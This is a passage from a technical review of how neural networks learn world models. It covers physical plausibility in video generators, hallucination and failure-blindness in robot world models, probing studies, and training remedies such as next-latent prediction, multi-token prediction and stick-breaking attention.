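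They conclude that the models generalise by imitating the most similar training example. The colour results support this well, but "similar" is hard to define. In one test, they trained a model on fast balls moving left or right, then gave it a slow ball moving right. The ball sometimes reversed direction in the generated video, and they suggest this happened because the closest training example was a ball moving left. But the slow ball, moving right at speed 1, was closer in velocity to every rightward training example than to any leftward one. The model must therefore have been matching something other than velocity, perhaps the images themselves, in which a slow ball barely moves.

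The models were much better at combining familiar things in new ways. Kang and colleagues simulated scenes with four of eight types of object, such as bars, jars and balls, giving 70 possible combinations. They trained models on some of these and tested them on ten others. Human judges found physical violations in 67% of the test videos when the model had trained on 6 combinations, 18% with 30, and 10% with 60. The number of training videos rose with the number of combinations, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects, but extra videos of the same kind had done little to improve predictions for balls at unfamiliar speeds.

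The experiments show that a model can make near-perfect predictions without learning a general law of motion. But these models were small and trained only on simple simulations, so a model trained on vast amounts of real video might not fail the same tests.

### Does the prediction depend on the action?

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied a larger model that responds to actions. They trained it, with 350 million parameters, on video from 200 simulated games and robot tasks. They use "hallucination" for predictions that look plausible but depart from what the simulator would do, and they link three kinds to different parts of the model:

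- Perceptual hallucination comes from the encoder and decoder. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model may put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze it saw in training.
- Action-marginalised hallucination means that the prediction barely depends on the action. The video looks fine, but the user has no real control over it.
- Scene-diverging hallucination builds up over many steps and ends in an impossible event, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

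Ordinary accuracy scores can miss the second kind. Suppose that in every training video of the five-position line, the agent walks right until it reaches the end. A model can predict these videos perfectly without using the commands. Such a model will show the agent moving right even when a user presses "left".

Hansen and Wang test whether a model uses actions by shuffling them. They give the model a real history and measure its error in predicting the next frame, first with the true action and then with an action from a different example. If the model uses actions, the wrong ones should make its predictions worse. They count a model as ignoring actions if its error with shuffled actions is less than 1.1 times its error with true ones.

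The test only works if the actions in the sample vary. If every agent is moving right, shuffling the actions changes nothing, and the ratio will be 1 even for a model that uses actions properly. A high ratio shows that actions affect the model's prediction, but not that the predicted effects are correct.

Hansen and Wang argue that all three kinds of hallucination result from gaps in the training data. They developed three warning signs that can be computed without knowing the correct answer, such as how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise. Each had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the actual error over 9,000 test sequences. The sequences came from all 200 tasks, so part of this correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between tasks rather than an ability to detect bad predictions within one task.

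Their first remedy is to change how often the model trains on each task. The 20 tasks with the most video made up 26% of all frames, and the 20 with the least made up 0.7%. Sampling every task equally raised the action-shuffling ratio by 0.29 and reduced the squared error of longer predictions by about 18%. In a comparison, only the encoder and decoder trained with equal sampling, while the next-frame predictor got the same amount of extra training with the old sampling. The ratio then rose by just 0.02, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

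The second remedy is to collect new data where the warning signs are strongest. Hansen and Wang tried this on ten tasks the model had never seen, using 50 recorded attempts per task. The table compares it with other ways of collecting the same amount of data. The second column shows how much better the model's predictions were than repeating the last frame, in decibels, so a negative number means the model did worse. Task completion scores run from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118.

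| New data | Gain over repeating the last frame | Action-shuffling ratio | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| Robot or player does nothing | +0.66 | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen by a warning sign | +3.00 | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | +4.02 | 2.34 | 0.390 |

Most of the improvement in the pictures came from simply having some data from the new tasks. Choosing actions by a warning sign made the pictures only slightly better than choosing them at random, though it helped more with the tasks. Better pictures didn't always lead to better decisions. Training on random actions greatly improved the predictions, but the task score fell from 0.276 to 0.228. Each score is based on three attempts per task, so the drop may be due to chance.

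These results are good evidence that wider coverage reduces hallucination. They are weaker evidence for Hansen and Wang's claim that hallucination is "inherently" a matter of coverage, because the experiments used only one model size and design, and only simulated tasks.

### Missed grasps that become successes

Real robots provide a stricter test, because the generated video can be compared with a recording of what the same movements did. For *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded robots and human hands picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening or closing drawers. A model receives the first image and the recorded movements and has to generate the rest of the video, usually about two minutes. In the episodes with human operators, about 40% of the attempts fail. In one example, the real gripper misses the fruit, but the generated gripper picks it up.

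All seven models tested were much better at showing the robot than the objects it handled. Over the first 30 seconds, NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 out of 100 for matching the position of the arm and 45.4 for matching the object. The arm's path follows almost directly from the commands, whereas the object's path depends on whether and how the gripper touches it. The object score also falls if the object changes appearance, so it doesn't measure position alone.

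A model can match the real robot's arm and still get the outcome wrong. In one drawer video, the arm and drawer scored 80.8 for alignment, but the model left open a drawer that the real robot had closed, so it scored zero for the outcome. Every model's overall score fell over longer videos. Cosmos 3 dropped from 54.0 for the first 30 seconds to 26.6 for the full episodes, and the best model, GE-Sim 2.0, dropped from 73.9 to 63.3. GE-Sim had an advantage because its developers had already trained its base model on a closely related robot.

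Training without failures doesn't fully explain the missed grasps, because Duan and colleagues adapted the models to this robot with recordings in which about 20% of attempts were failed or clumsy. But the scores combine successful and failed attempts, so we can't tell from them how often a model turns a failure into a success.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *World Models Dream of Success*. They took successful recordings, changed the robot's movements partway through, for example by weakening its grip, and ran the new movements to see whether they worked. One of the models they tested, Cosmos Policy, predicts a value for success along with future images. On one set of simulated tasks, it gave a value above 0.5 to 79% of the failures and only about 70% of the successes. Its values failed to separate successes from failures, which was a bigger problem than their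 being too high overall.

Training on these altered attempts cut the share of failures with a value above 0.5 to 30%, and raised the chance that a random success would get a higher value than a random failure from 0.50 to 0.74. It also raised the share of successes that the model rated as failures from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, the model still couldn't tell success from failure. With a physical robot arm, a different model's predicted videos of failures looked more like a success than a failure in 27 of 30 cases after ordinary extra training, compared with 10 of 30 after one run of the new training and 12 of 30 after another.

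Xu and colleagues also compared altered attempts with the same number of failures that a robot had made by itself. The average gap between the values for success and failure was 0.124 with the altered attempts and 0.014 with the robot's own failures. The gap was probably larger with the altered attempts because they show different actions from the same starting point, so the model has to use the action to predict the result.

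Insensitivity to failure matters when developers use a world model to decide whether a robot is ready. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran robot control programs in seven world models and in a standard simulator. They looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving a basket, that made a program's success rate fall in the simulator. In 95.2% of the tests on one set of tasks, the world models understated the change in success rate. Understatement was the more likely kind of error because they had selected scenes where the true change was substantial. Even so, a developer who relied on these models would miss many of the conditions under which a robot stops working.

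### Unusual tools

General video generators have trained on far more varied material than the robot models, but they also do worse in rare situations. Li, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *TAILOR*, wrote 80 tasks that require a tool and gave each one a normal tool, two unusual tools that would work and two that would not. For example, a heavy book can drive in a nail, but a sponge can't cut a carrot. In half of the prompts, they told the model what should happen. The table shows the share of checklist questions about the interaction and its result that human judges marked as correct for OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1:

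| Model | Result stated in the prompt? | Normal tool | Unusual tool | Impossible tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | No | 72% | 49% | 45% |
| Sora 2 | Yes | 70% | 46% | 47% |
| Veo 3.1 | No | 80% | 47% | 42% |
| Veo 3.1 | Yes | 79% | 45% | 44% |

Telling the models the result made almost no difference. It should have helped if their only problem were predicting what would happen. They seem to have trouble producing an unusual event even on request, and they often produce a familiar one instead. In one type of failure, a walnut cracks open even though the tool touching it is too soft to break it.

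The scores don't measure physics alone. Judges also gave Sora 2 lower marks with impossible tools than with normal ones for picture quality and for including the right objects with the right properties (48% versus 83%). Some of the videos therefore never showed the situation being tested.

Two other benchmarks suggest that models also struggle to keep track of a scene. In *Apple-π* (2026), models did worse when the result of one physical law became the starting point for another than when only one law applied. In *WorldProbe* (2026), an agent explored generated worlds for up to three minutes. Recent models kept picture quality high for longer but were still poor at keeping places consistent over time.

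### Physics that a probe can read

There is also evidence that video generators encode more about physics than their videos show. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran the generation process of three diffusion models backwards, from real and simulated videos towards noise, and recorded the models' activations along the way. They then trained linear probes on these activations to classify whether a video was physically possible.

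The probes were right 81.27% of the time for the generator WAN-1.3B, compared with 71.36% for V-JEPA 2, a model that learns by predicting hidden parts of a video in an abstract form instead of as pixels. Probes applied to the compressed video before it entered the generator were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, so the generator's processing must have made the violations easier to detect. Probes could also recover a ball's starting position and velocity from simulations by Kang and colleagues. The fit was almost perfect for position ($R^2$ of at least 0.99) and good for velocity (0.88 to 0.99 or higher).

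The comparison with V-JEPA depends on the type of probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) found that on a different benchmark, linear probes did badly with every type of model. The V-JEPA models scored between 43% and 48% with linear probes, but more than 93% with probes that could combine information over time. A linear probe may therefore understate how much physics V-JEPA represents, so V-JEPA's lower score doesn't show that it represents less than a generator does.

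The ball results don't contradict those of Kang and colleagues either. Esmati and colleagues used the same kind of video but different models, and they didn't test whether those models continued the videos correctly at unfamiliar speeds. Velocity is also visible in a finished video, as the change in the ball's position from frame to frame. Reading it from the activations therefore shows that the model has kept this information, but not that it has learned that a moving ball keeps its velocity.

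More generally, recognising a mistake is easier than avoiding one. The probes worked on finished videos, in which any impossible event had already happened, whereas a generator has to produce the right event. A model might encode that something is wrong when an object vanishes and still generate videos in which objects vanish. Similarly, a chess network's activations could reveal that a move was illegal even as the network played it.

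Esmati and colleagues looked for causes by adding noise to one layer at a time while the model generated a video. The probes' rating of the video's plausibility often fell most when the noise was in early layers, although physical information was easiest to read from later ones. But noise damages everything a layer does, so the result can't show that the model was using the physical information that the probes read. They accept that their results are mostly correlational.

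The edits to Othello-GPT's board were more informative because they changed one fact and left the rest alone. Researchers could similarly change the velocity encoded in a video generator and check whether the ball then moves at the new speed. If it did, they could read the encoded velocity in videos where a ball speeds up for no reason. A correct value would mean that the model had the right state but rendered it incorrectly, while a wrong value would mean that the state itself was wrong, as it was for the taxi's position in the Manhattan network.

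## Why does ordinary training leave these gaps, and what narrows them?

Some of the gaps come from what the training data leave out, and others from how a network learns from the data it gets. Changing the data has narrowed them the most so far, at least in the Manhattan networks. Researchers have also changed the training objective, the input format and the attention mechanism. Those changes let networks solve some small puzzles almost completely, but have only modestly changed how the Manhattan networks behave.

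### Moves that experts never make

Shortest routes include neither legal but wasteful turns nor turns into buildings, so a network trained on them has no data that distinguishes unwise moves from impossible ones. A chess model trained on good games has the same problem.

The routes contain indirect evidence about the streets. A turn that is wasteful for one passenger is on the best route for another, so most streets probably appear somewhere in the data. A model could combine the routes into a map by using the fact that the streets are the same whatever the destination. The loss doesn't require a model to use that fact, and the networks trained on efficient routes seem to have made little use of it.

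Beckmann and colleagues consider the data the "most important lever" for the quality of a network's internal map. The original random-walk network was also much larger than the shortest-path one, but Beckmann and colleagues measured another random-walk network of almost the same size as the shortest-path network:

| Measurement | Shortest paths, 89 million parameters | Random walks, 88 million parameters |
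|---|---|---|
| Intersections read with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.7% |
| Success with adversarial detours at 75% of steps | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| Compression score | 0.101 | 0.523 |

Size therefore can't explain the difference. The small random-walk network has 48 layers instead of 12 and was trained on many more routes. The extra layers and routes may have helped, but the noisy-path network had both and still did badly.

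Training on random walks produces less efficient routes. The large random-walk network's successful routes were typically 3.7 times as long as necessary, while the shortest-path network found the best route 97% of the time. One compromise is to train on random walks first and efficient routes afterwards, but the Manhattan studies used only one kind of data at a time. Zhong and colleagues did mix short routes with detours and corrections when they trained networks on artificial graphs of 100 nodes, but they didn't compare this with training on short routes alone.

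Random behaviour can also leave large gaps. On a line of 1,000 positions, an agent that starts in the middle and moves at random needs about 375,000 steps on average to reach an end. In Manhattan, few random walks are still far from their destination late in the ride, and the network made most of its illegal turns in that situation. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding such rides to the training data but haven't tested the idea.

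Another remedy is to teach the rules directly. Balogh and Jelasity tried this by training chess networks to give every legal move equal probability, but the networks still weren't sound. The method also requires someone to know the rules already, so it doesn't help when the aim is to learn them from records.

### Shortcuts through the history

Even when the training data has good coverage, how a network uses it depends partly on the architecture. A recurrent network has to compress everything it will need later into a fixed-size state that it updates at each step. A transformer can attend to any earlier token, so it doesn't have to compress the history this way.

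*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies how transformers avoid working step by step. Suppose a button turns a lamp on and off, and each token is either "press" or "wait". The step-by-step method remembers whether the lamp is on and changes the answer at every press. A transformer can get the same answer without tracking the lamp's state, by using attention to count all the presses and then working out whether the total is odd. This takes one layer, whereas following the lamp step by step would take about one layer per token.

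Liu and colleagues call a solution of this kind a shortcut, even when it gives exactly the right answer, as the count does. They prove that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose number of layers grows only logarithmically with sequence length. The method combines neighbouring moves into pairs, then pairs into groups of four, and so on, so ten rounds cover 1,024 moves. Two layers are enough for a line of any length on which moving into a wall does nothing.

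The step-by-step rule for the lamp has only two cases, "change" and "keep", and it works for any number of presses. The counting method is riskier for a network that learns from examples, because it needs the right answer for every possible count. If all the training histories contain between 5 and 15 presses, the network has no example from which to learn whether 18 is odd.

Liu and colleagues found that transformers trained in the standard way learned shortcuts for simulating a wide variety of automata. These shortcuts worked poorly on unfamiliar inputs, including sequences of lengths not seen in training. When the researchers had the transformer output intermediate states and biased its attention towards recent tokens, it learned the step-by-step method.

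A transformer may also find something close to that method without help. The large network trained on random walks in Manhattan mostly updates its last few known positions instead of adding up all its turns, so a counting shortcut is unlikely to be the main cause of its errors.

### Training a network to predict its own next state

A more general remedy is to reward the network for having a state that it can update. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, first posted in November 2025, does this by adding a second prediction task. Its aim is to turn the transformer's final-layer activations, $h_t$, into a belief state, which is a summary that predicts the future as well as the whole history does:

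$$P(x_{t+1}, x_{t+2}, \dots \mid h_t) = P(x_{t+1}, x_{t+2}, \dots \mid x_1, \dots, x_t),$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_t$ are the tokens so far. For an agent that moves at random on the line of five positions, its position is a belief state.

Ordinary training requires only that $h_t$ give the right probabilities for the next token. Positions 2 and 3 allow the same three moves with the same probabilities, so a network can have identical final activations for both. After the next move, it can process the history again to recover the difference.

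The new method trains a small second network alongside the transformer. This network receives $h_t$ and the next token, and it predicts $h_{t+1}$. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{next state}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}.$$

The next-state loss is the distance between the predicted and actual activations. The output loss measures how much the token probabilities produced by the predicted activations differ from those produced by the actual ones. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight these two added losses. Training treats the actual $h_{t+1}$ as a fixed target because the transformer could otherwise make the task easy by giving every history similar activations. After training, the transformer can run without the small network.

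Merging positions 2 and 3 now causes a prediction error. If their activations are identical, the small network must predict the same next state for both after "left". But "left" leads from 2 to 1 and from 3 to 2, and another "left" is legal only at 2. The transformer must have different activations at positions 1 and 2 to predict the next token, so at least one of the small network's predictions must be wrong. The transformer can remove this error only by giving positions 2 and 3 different activations before the move.

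A theorem in the paper generalises this argument. Suppose $h_t$ always gives exactly the right next-token probabilities, and the small network always predicts $h_{t+1}$ exactly from $h_t$ and the next token. Then $h_t$ is a belief state. The proof works backwards from the end of the sequence:

1. Just before the last token, $h_t$ gives the right probabilities for everything that remains, because only one token remains.
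2. Now go back one step, and assume that $h_{t+1}$ is enough to predict everything after it.
3. The activations $h_t$ give the probability of the next token. Together with that token, they also determine $h_{t+1}$, which predicts the rest.
4. So $h_t$ is enough to predict the whole future, and the same argument applies to every earlier step.

The theorem shows that the activations keep enough information for a belief state, but not that this belief state is compact. A complete copy of the history is also a belief state, and it is easy to update by adding the next token. Any pressure to discard information comes from other sources, such as the limited number of activations. The theorem also requires exact predictions, which real training only approximates, and only on the training distribution.

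### How much next-latent prediction helps in Manhattan

The paper compared next-latent prediction with ordinary training and with multi-token prediction, which trains a network to predict several tokens ahead. The networks used the 88-million-parameter design and trained on random walks through Manhattan for six passes through the data. The detours were random and came at 75% of steps.

| Training method | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with detours | Compression | Effective dimensions of the activations |
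|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 85% | 0.65 | 160 |
| Multi-token | 98.1% | 95% | 0.64 | 58 |
| Next-latent | 98.7% | 95% | 0.71 | 53 |

The last column estimates how many independent directions the activations use. Next-latent prediction had the best compression score but tied with multi-token prediction on detours, so the paper's statement that this method beat every alternative on every measure is slightly too strong.

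Beckmann and colleagues found smaller improvements in behaviour when they independently compared two networks of this size:

| Measurement | Ordinary | Next-latent |
|---|---|---|
| Next intersection recovered by a probe | 81.9% | 94.8% |
| Intersections whose exact set of legal turns was recovered | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| Intersections where the position edit usually worked | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| Map trips with no illegal turn | 96.7% | 97.3% |
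| Success with adversarial detours at 75% of steps | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| Compression | 0.523 | 0.556 |

The largest gain is in recovering the next intersection, where the probe's error rate fell by about 70%. That probe predicts the next position from the current activations, and the extra loss trains the network to support nearly the same prediction. The network's routes hardly improved. Even if each detour score came from 10,000 rides, a difference of one percentage point could be due to chance.

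The two detour tests aren't directly comparable, because one used random detours and the other adversarial ones. The compression tests also differed, because the next-latent paper only tested trips whose shortest route was at most 50 moves, whereas the original study allowed up to 100. Compression falls sharply as the destination gets farther away, so the shorter trips probably raised the scores for every training method. This difference in trip length also weakens the suggestion that the original network scored poorly because its training stopped early. Under the same test, the small network with ordinary training scored 0.523 and the original large one 0.524.

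The best evidence that the method produces a consistent update rule comes from a different task, tracking five objects as they change places. Two-layer transformers trained on sequences of 12 rearrangements failed on sequences of 36, with or without the extra loss. The useful rule was instead in a part that users would normally discard, the small network that had learned to predict the next state. This network was more than 95% accurate when it ran by itself, using the transformer only to set up the first state.

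### Always learning from correct histories

In ordinary training, known as teacher forcing, the network predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. This lets it learn from every position in a sequence at once, but gives it no practice at continuing after its own mistakes. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how this mismatch between training and generation, called exposure bias, can let one early mistake lead to a cascade of others.

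Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, identify a different problem, which can prevent a network from learning a task at all. Their example is a star-shaped graph with several arms extending from a central node. The prompt lists the graph's connections, the centre and a goal at the end of one arm. The network must write the path from the centre to the goal. An easy way to do this is to trace the path backwards from the goal and then reverse it.

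Teacher forcing gives the network an even easier way to predict most of the path. Once it sees the correct first node on the arm, it only has to look up which node comes next. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat doesn't help with the first step out of the centre, because every arm starts there. Since the cheat already predicts the later nodes, training on them no longer teaches the network to trace the path, and it has to learn the whole method from the one difficult token at the first step.

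Suppose there are five arms with four nodes each. A network that guesses the first node and looks up the other three will predict 80% of the nodes correctly during training, but it will reach the goal only 20% of the time. It would still score 100% on the next-token test, because every step it takes follows a real connection.

Both a transformer and Mamba failed at this task on new graphs of the same kind as those in training. Mamba carries a running summary of the history, so a transformer's ability to look back at every token can't be the only cause. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the network to predict the whole path without seeing any of the correct answer, which worked in some settings. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this remedy was inconsistent but still counts the remedy as evidence that teacher forcing causes the problem.

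The explanation applies to tasks where predicting an early token requires working out a later one. It is less useful for the original Manhattan failure, since the shortest-path network usually chose the best route from the start. That network's training data lacked routes that contain a wasteful turn.

### Predicting several tokens ahead

Multi-token prediction gives the network a reason to look beyond the next token. It adds $K$ further predictions at each position, all made without seeing the tokens in between:

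$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_1 + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}_{k+1},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_j$ is the loss for predicting the token $j$ places ahead and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the extra predictions.

The line of five positions shows why predicting more than one move ahead might improve a world model. When the agent moves at random, positions 2 and 3 give the same probabilities for the next move. But the move after that is "left" with probability 2/9 from position 2 and 1/3 from position 3. Training a network to predict two moves ahead therefore rewards it for separating the positions immediately.

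In the next-latent paper, predicting farther ahead improved results on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine four numbers to reach a target. Models given ordinary training solved 33.1% of the puzzles. Multi-token prediction raised this to 39.2% with one extra token, 49.7% with four and 57.3% with eight. Next-latent prediction reached 54.8% when it predicted only one state ahead and 58.7% with eight. Unlike multi-token prediction, it also solved nearly every case on the star-shaped graphs at all three sizes tested.

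Training a network to predict farther ahead can also make it worse at learning which steps are legal. Zhong and colleagues illustrate this with a small world that has two routes, A to C to E and B to D to E. A network trained only to predict the next step learns that A leads to C. A network that must also predict two steps ahead learns that both C and D lead to E. From A, it could then predict E through D as well as through C, so training strengthens a link from A to D, a step that doesn't exist in this world.

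They found the same effect in transformers trained on an artificial street map with 100 nodes. In test cases where an illegal shortcut to a later step was available, transformers with ordinary training gave legal moves a total probability of 99.8%, compared with 98.9% for those trained to predict four tokens at once. If those probabilities held at every step, a route of 20 sampled moves would be entirely legal about 96% of the time with ordinary training and 80% with multi-token prediction.

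Their remedy adds two losses. One compares the network's prediction of a later state with the state it reaches after reading the correct tokens in between, much as next-latent prediction does. The other compares the predicted state with the vector that represents the later token. With this anchored version, legal moves had a probability of 99.4%, higher than with plain multi-token prediction but lower than with ordinary training.

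They also tried both versions on the shortest-path data from Manhattan, with detours at 1% of steps:

| Training method | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 69.2% |
| Eight tokens | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 71.6% |
| Eight tokens, anchored | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 73.3% |

The gains in compression and detours are about twice the statistical uncertainty, and the fall in distinction precision is larger than either gain. The anchored network treats equivalent histories alike slightly more often, but it also draws more false distinctions between different states. Both versions score well below the compression of about 0.5 that ordinary training on random walks achieves. This is the best evidence that the training objective can't make up for the information missing from efficient routes.

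### Helping a network find the laws of motion

The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues predicted planets' positions well but forces badly. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu and colleagues attribute the poor force predictions partly to the form of the network's input. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins, and each bin started with its own random vector. Training had turned these vectors into only a rough spatial map, with an $R^2$ of about 0.86.

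To find out what makes a good spatial map emerge, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on a point moving back and forth along a line. They varied the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$, and found that the error in the learned map followed the rule

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}.$$

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The rule fits experiments with up to 1,024 bins. With 7,000 bins, extra data helped less and less as the training set grew towards 100 million tokens. Reducing the number of bins to 128 greatly improved the map, but bins that are too wide make predictions imprecise.

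The alternative is to use ordinary numbers for the coordinates. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that tokens worked better, probably because, as Liu and colleagues found, small errors in continuous predictions quickly grow when the network builds on its own output. When Liu and colleagues gave each network 50 points of an orbit and had it generate the next 50, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away.

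Their solution was to add random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong histories instead of only correct ones. With a moderate amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers beat the best token-based networks at every size of training set. Without noise, the number-based networks could do worse when the training set was large, which fits Vafa and colleagues' experience.

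Good predictions still didn't lead to Newton's law. Networks that received the last 100 positions represented the ellipse better than the force. Networks represented the force better only when Liu and colleagues cut the context to two positions.

Those two positions supply much of the answer. If the time between observations, $\Delta t$, is short, Newton's mechanics gives the next position as

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2 a_t,$$

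where $r_t$ is the current position and $a_t$ is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The first two terms simply continue the planet's recent motion. The acceleration is all that remains to be worked out, so a network that predicts accurately from two positions must compute something equivalent to the force. The identical central mass in all the orbits made this easier.

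Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more. A scientist looking for an unknown law wouldn't know how much history to keep. Choosing by prediction error would have led to the wrong answer here, since networks with longer contexts made better predictions. The experiments show convincingly that a transformer can represent force under the right constraints, but not how to choose those constraints without knowing the law. Liu and colleagues also tested their networks with linear probes, so we don't yet know whether the networks would give correct answers about force after fine-tuning on a few examples.

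### Attention that finds the latest change

In some worlds, we can reasonably know in advance which part of the history matters. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner, 2025) uses this knowledge in a study of planning. STRIPS is a long-established way of describing a world as a list of facts that are either true or false. Each action requires certain facts to be true and changes which facts are true. To stack block A on block B, for example, a robot must be holding A, and B must be clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. Afterwards, A is on B, and B is no longer clear.

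To judge whether an action is legal, one only needs the latest change to each fact it requires. If something was placed on B long ago and removed recently, only the removal matters. Standard attention, called softmax, gives two equally relevant actions equal weight unless information about their order separates them. Núñez-Molina and colleagues instead used stick-breaking attention, which starts with the most recent action and works backwards. If $s_j$ is the relevance of action $j$ on a scale from 0 to 1, its weight when the network judges action $i$ is

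$$w_j = s_j \prod_{k=j+1}^{i-1}(1-s_k).$$

If the removal has a relevance of 1, it gets all the weight, and the earlier placement gets $1 \times (1-1) = 0$.

They trained transformers to classify each action in a sequence as legal or illegal. In four of the five worlds, training sequences had up to 50 actions and test sequences up to 200. In the fifth, a maze, the limits were 200 and 400. A sequence counted as correct only if the transformer classified every action in it correctly.

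| World | Stick-breaking | Softmax, sinusoidal positions | Softmax, rotary positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 99.8% | 23.7% | 36.3% |
| Car ferry | 99.9% | 25.8% | 53.0% |
| Sliding tiles | 99.7% | 25.3% | 40.2% |
| Maze | 95.8% | 51.0% | 57.8% |
| Parcel delivery | 98.7% | 28.1% | 41.2% |

Every network in the table was at least 99.4% accurate on the training sequences. The scores in the sinusoidal column suggest that those networks began to fail when sequences exceeded the training length. The researchers chose test lengths evenly between zero and the maximum, so about a quarter of the test sequences, or half in the maze, were no longer than those in training. A network that was correct only on these sequences would score about 25%, or 50% in the maze, which is close to the actual results.

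The stick-breaking network also has no position encodings, the signals that tell a transformer where each token comes in a sequence. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the attention rule from the effect of removing these encodings. Unfamiliar token positions could explain much of the failure, as they might for the chess networks that broke down after move 150.

Núñez-Molina and colleagues then extracted the rules of each world from the trained networks. They had added artificial test actions to the training data, each legal only if a particular fact is true. They reconstructed the full state after each step by querying the networks about which test actions were legal, then worked out what each action requires and changes. An ordinary planning program used the extracted rules to solve new problems.

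Rules extracted from short sequences produced correct plans every time in four worlds and 98% of the time in the maze, even for the softmax networks. With long sequences, the rules extracted from the sinusoidal networks produced correct plans at most 1% of the time. The softmax networks had therefore learned enough for the rules to be recovered but couldn't apply them reliably over long histories. This resembles the random-walk network in Manhattan, which has a good map but loses its place on long, unusual rides.

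These networks had help that the Manhattan networks lacked. Half of the actions in their training sequences were chosen because they were illegal, and every action was labeled, so the networks didn't have to infer from a move's absence whether it was impossible or just unwise. The researchers also supplied the list of facts for the test actions. But more built-in structure didn't always help. A transformer designed to mirror STRIPS, with a separate attention head for each fact, was harder to train and less reliable than the stick-breaking transformer.

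### Which remedies have worked at larger scale?

Of these remedies, researchers have tested only random-walk training in a Manhattan model with more than a billion parameters. The Manhattan tests of next-latent and multi-token prediction used models with roughly 90 million parameters. The orbit and planning studies used simplified worlds, with at most 100 facts in the planning problems, and the experiments on bins used two-layer transformers.

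The next-latent paper trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. Average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests rose only from 58.82% to 59.21%, and next-token prediction got slightly worse. The multiple-choice tests don't measure coherence, so they can't show whether the larger models had better world models.

Multi-token prediction is already common in very large models. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among those trained with it. Developers value it partly because it speeds up text generation by letting the model draft several tokens and then check them together.

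Teoh argues that much of the standard training signal for the extra predictions is noise. Let $p$ be the model's early prediction of a token, $q$ its own prediction once it has read the tokens in between, and $x$ the token that actually comes. The error that drives training splits into two parts:

$$p - x = (p - q) + (q - x).$$

The first part moves the early prediction towards the later, better-informed one. The second varies randomly with which token occurs, and even a perfect model couldn't remove that randomness. Teoh's version uses only the first part to train the main network and the extra predictors. In models with 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, it improved next-token prediction, speed and accuracy on standard tasks. Testing whether it also reduces the illegal shortcuts that Zhong and colleagues found would require a world whose rules are known.
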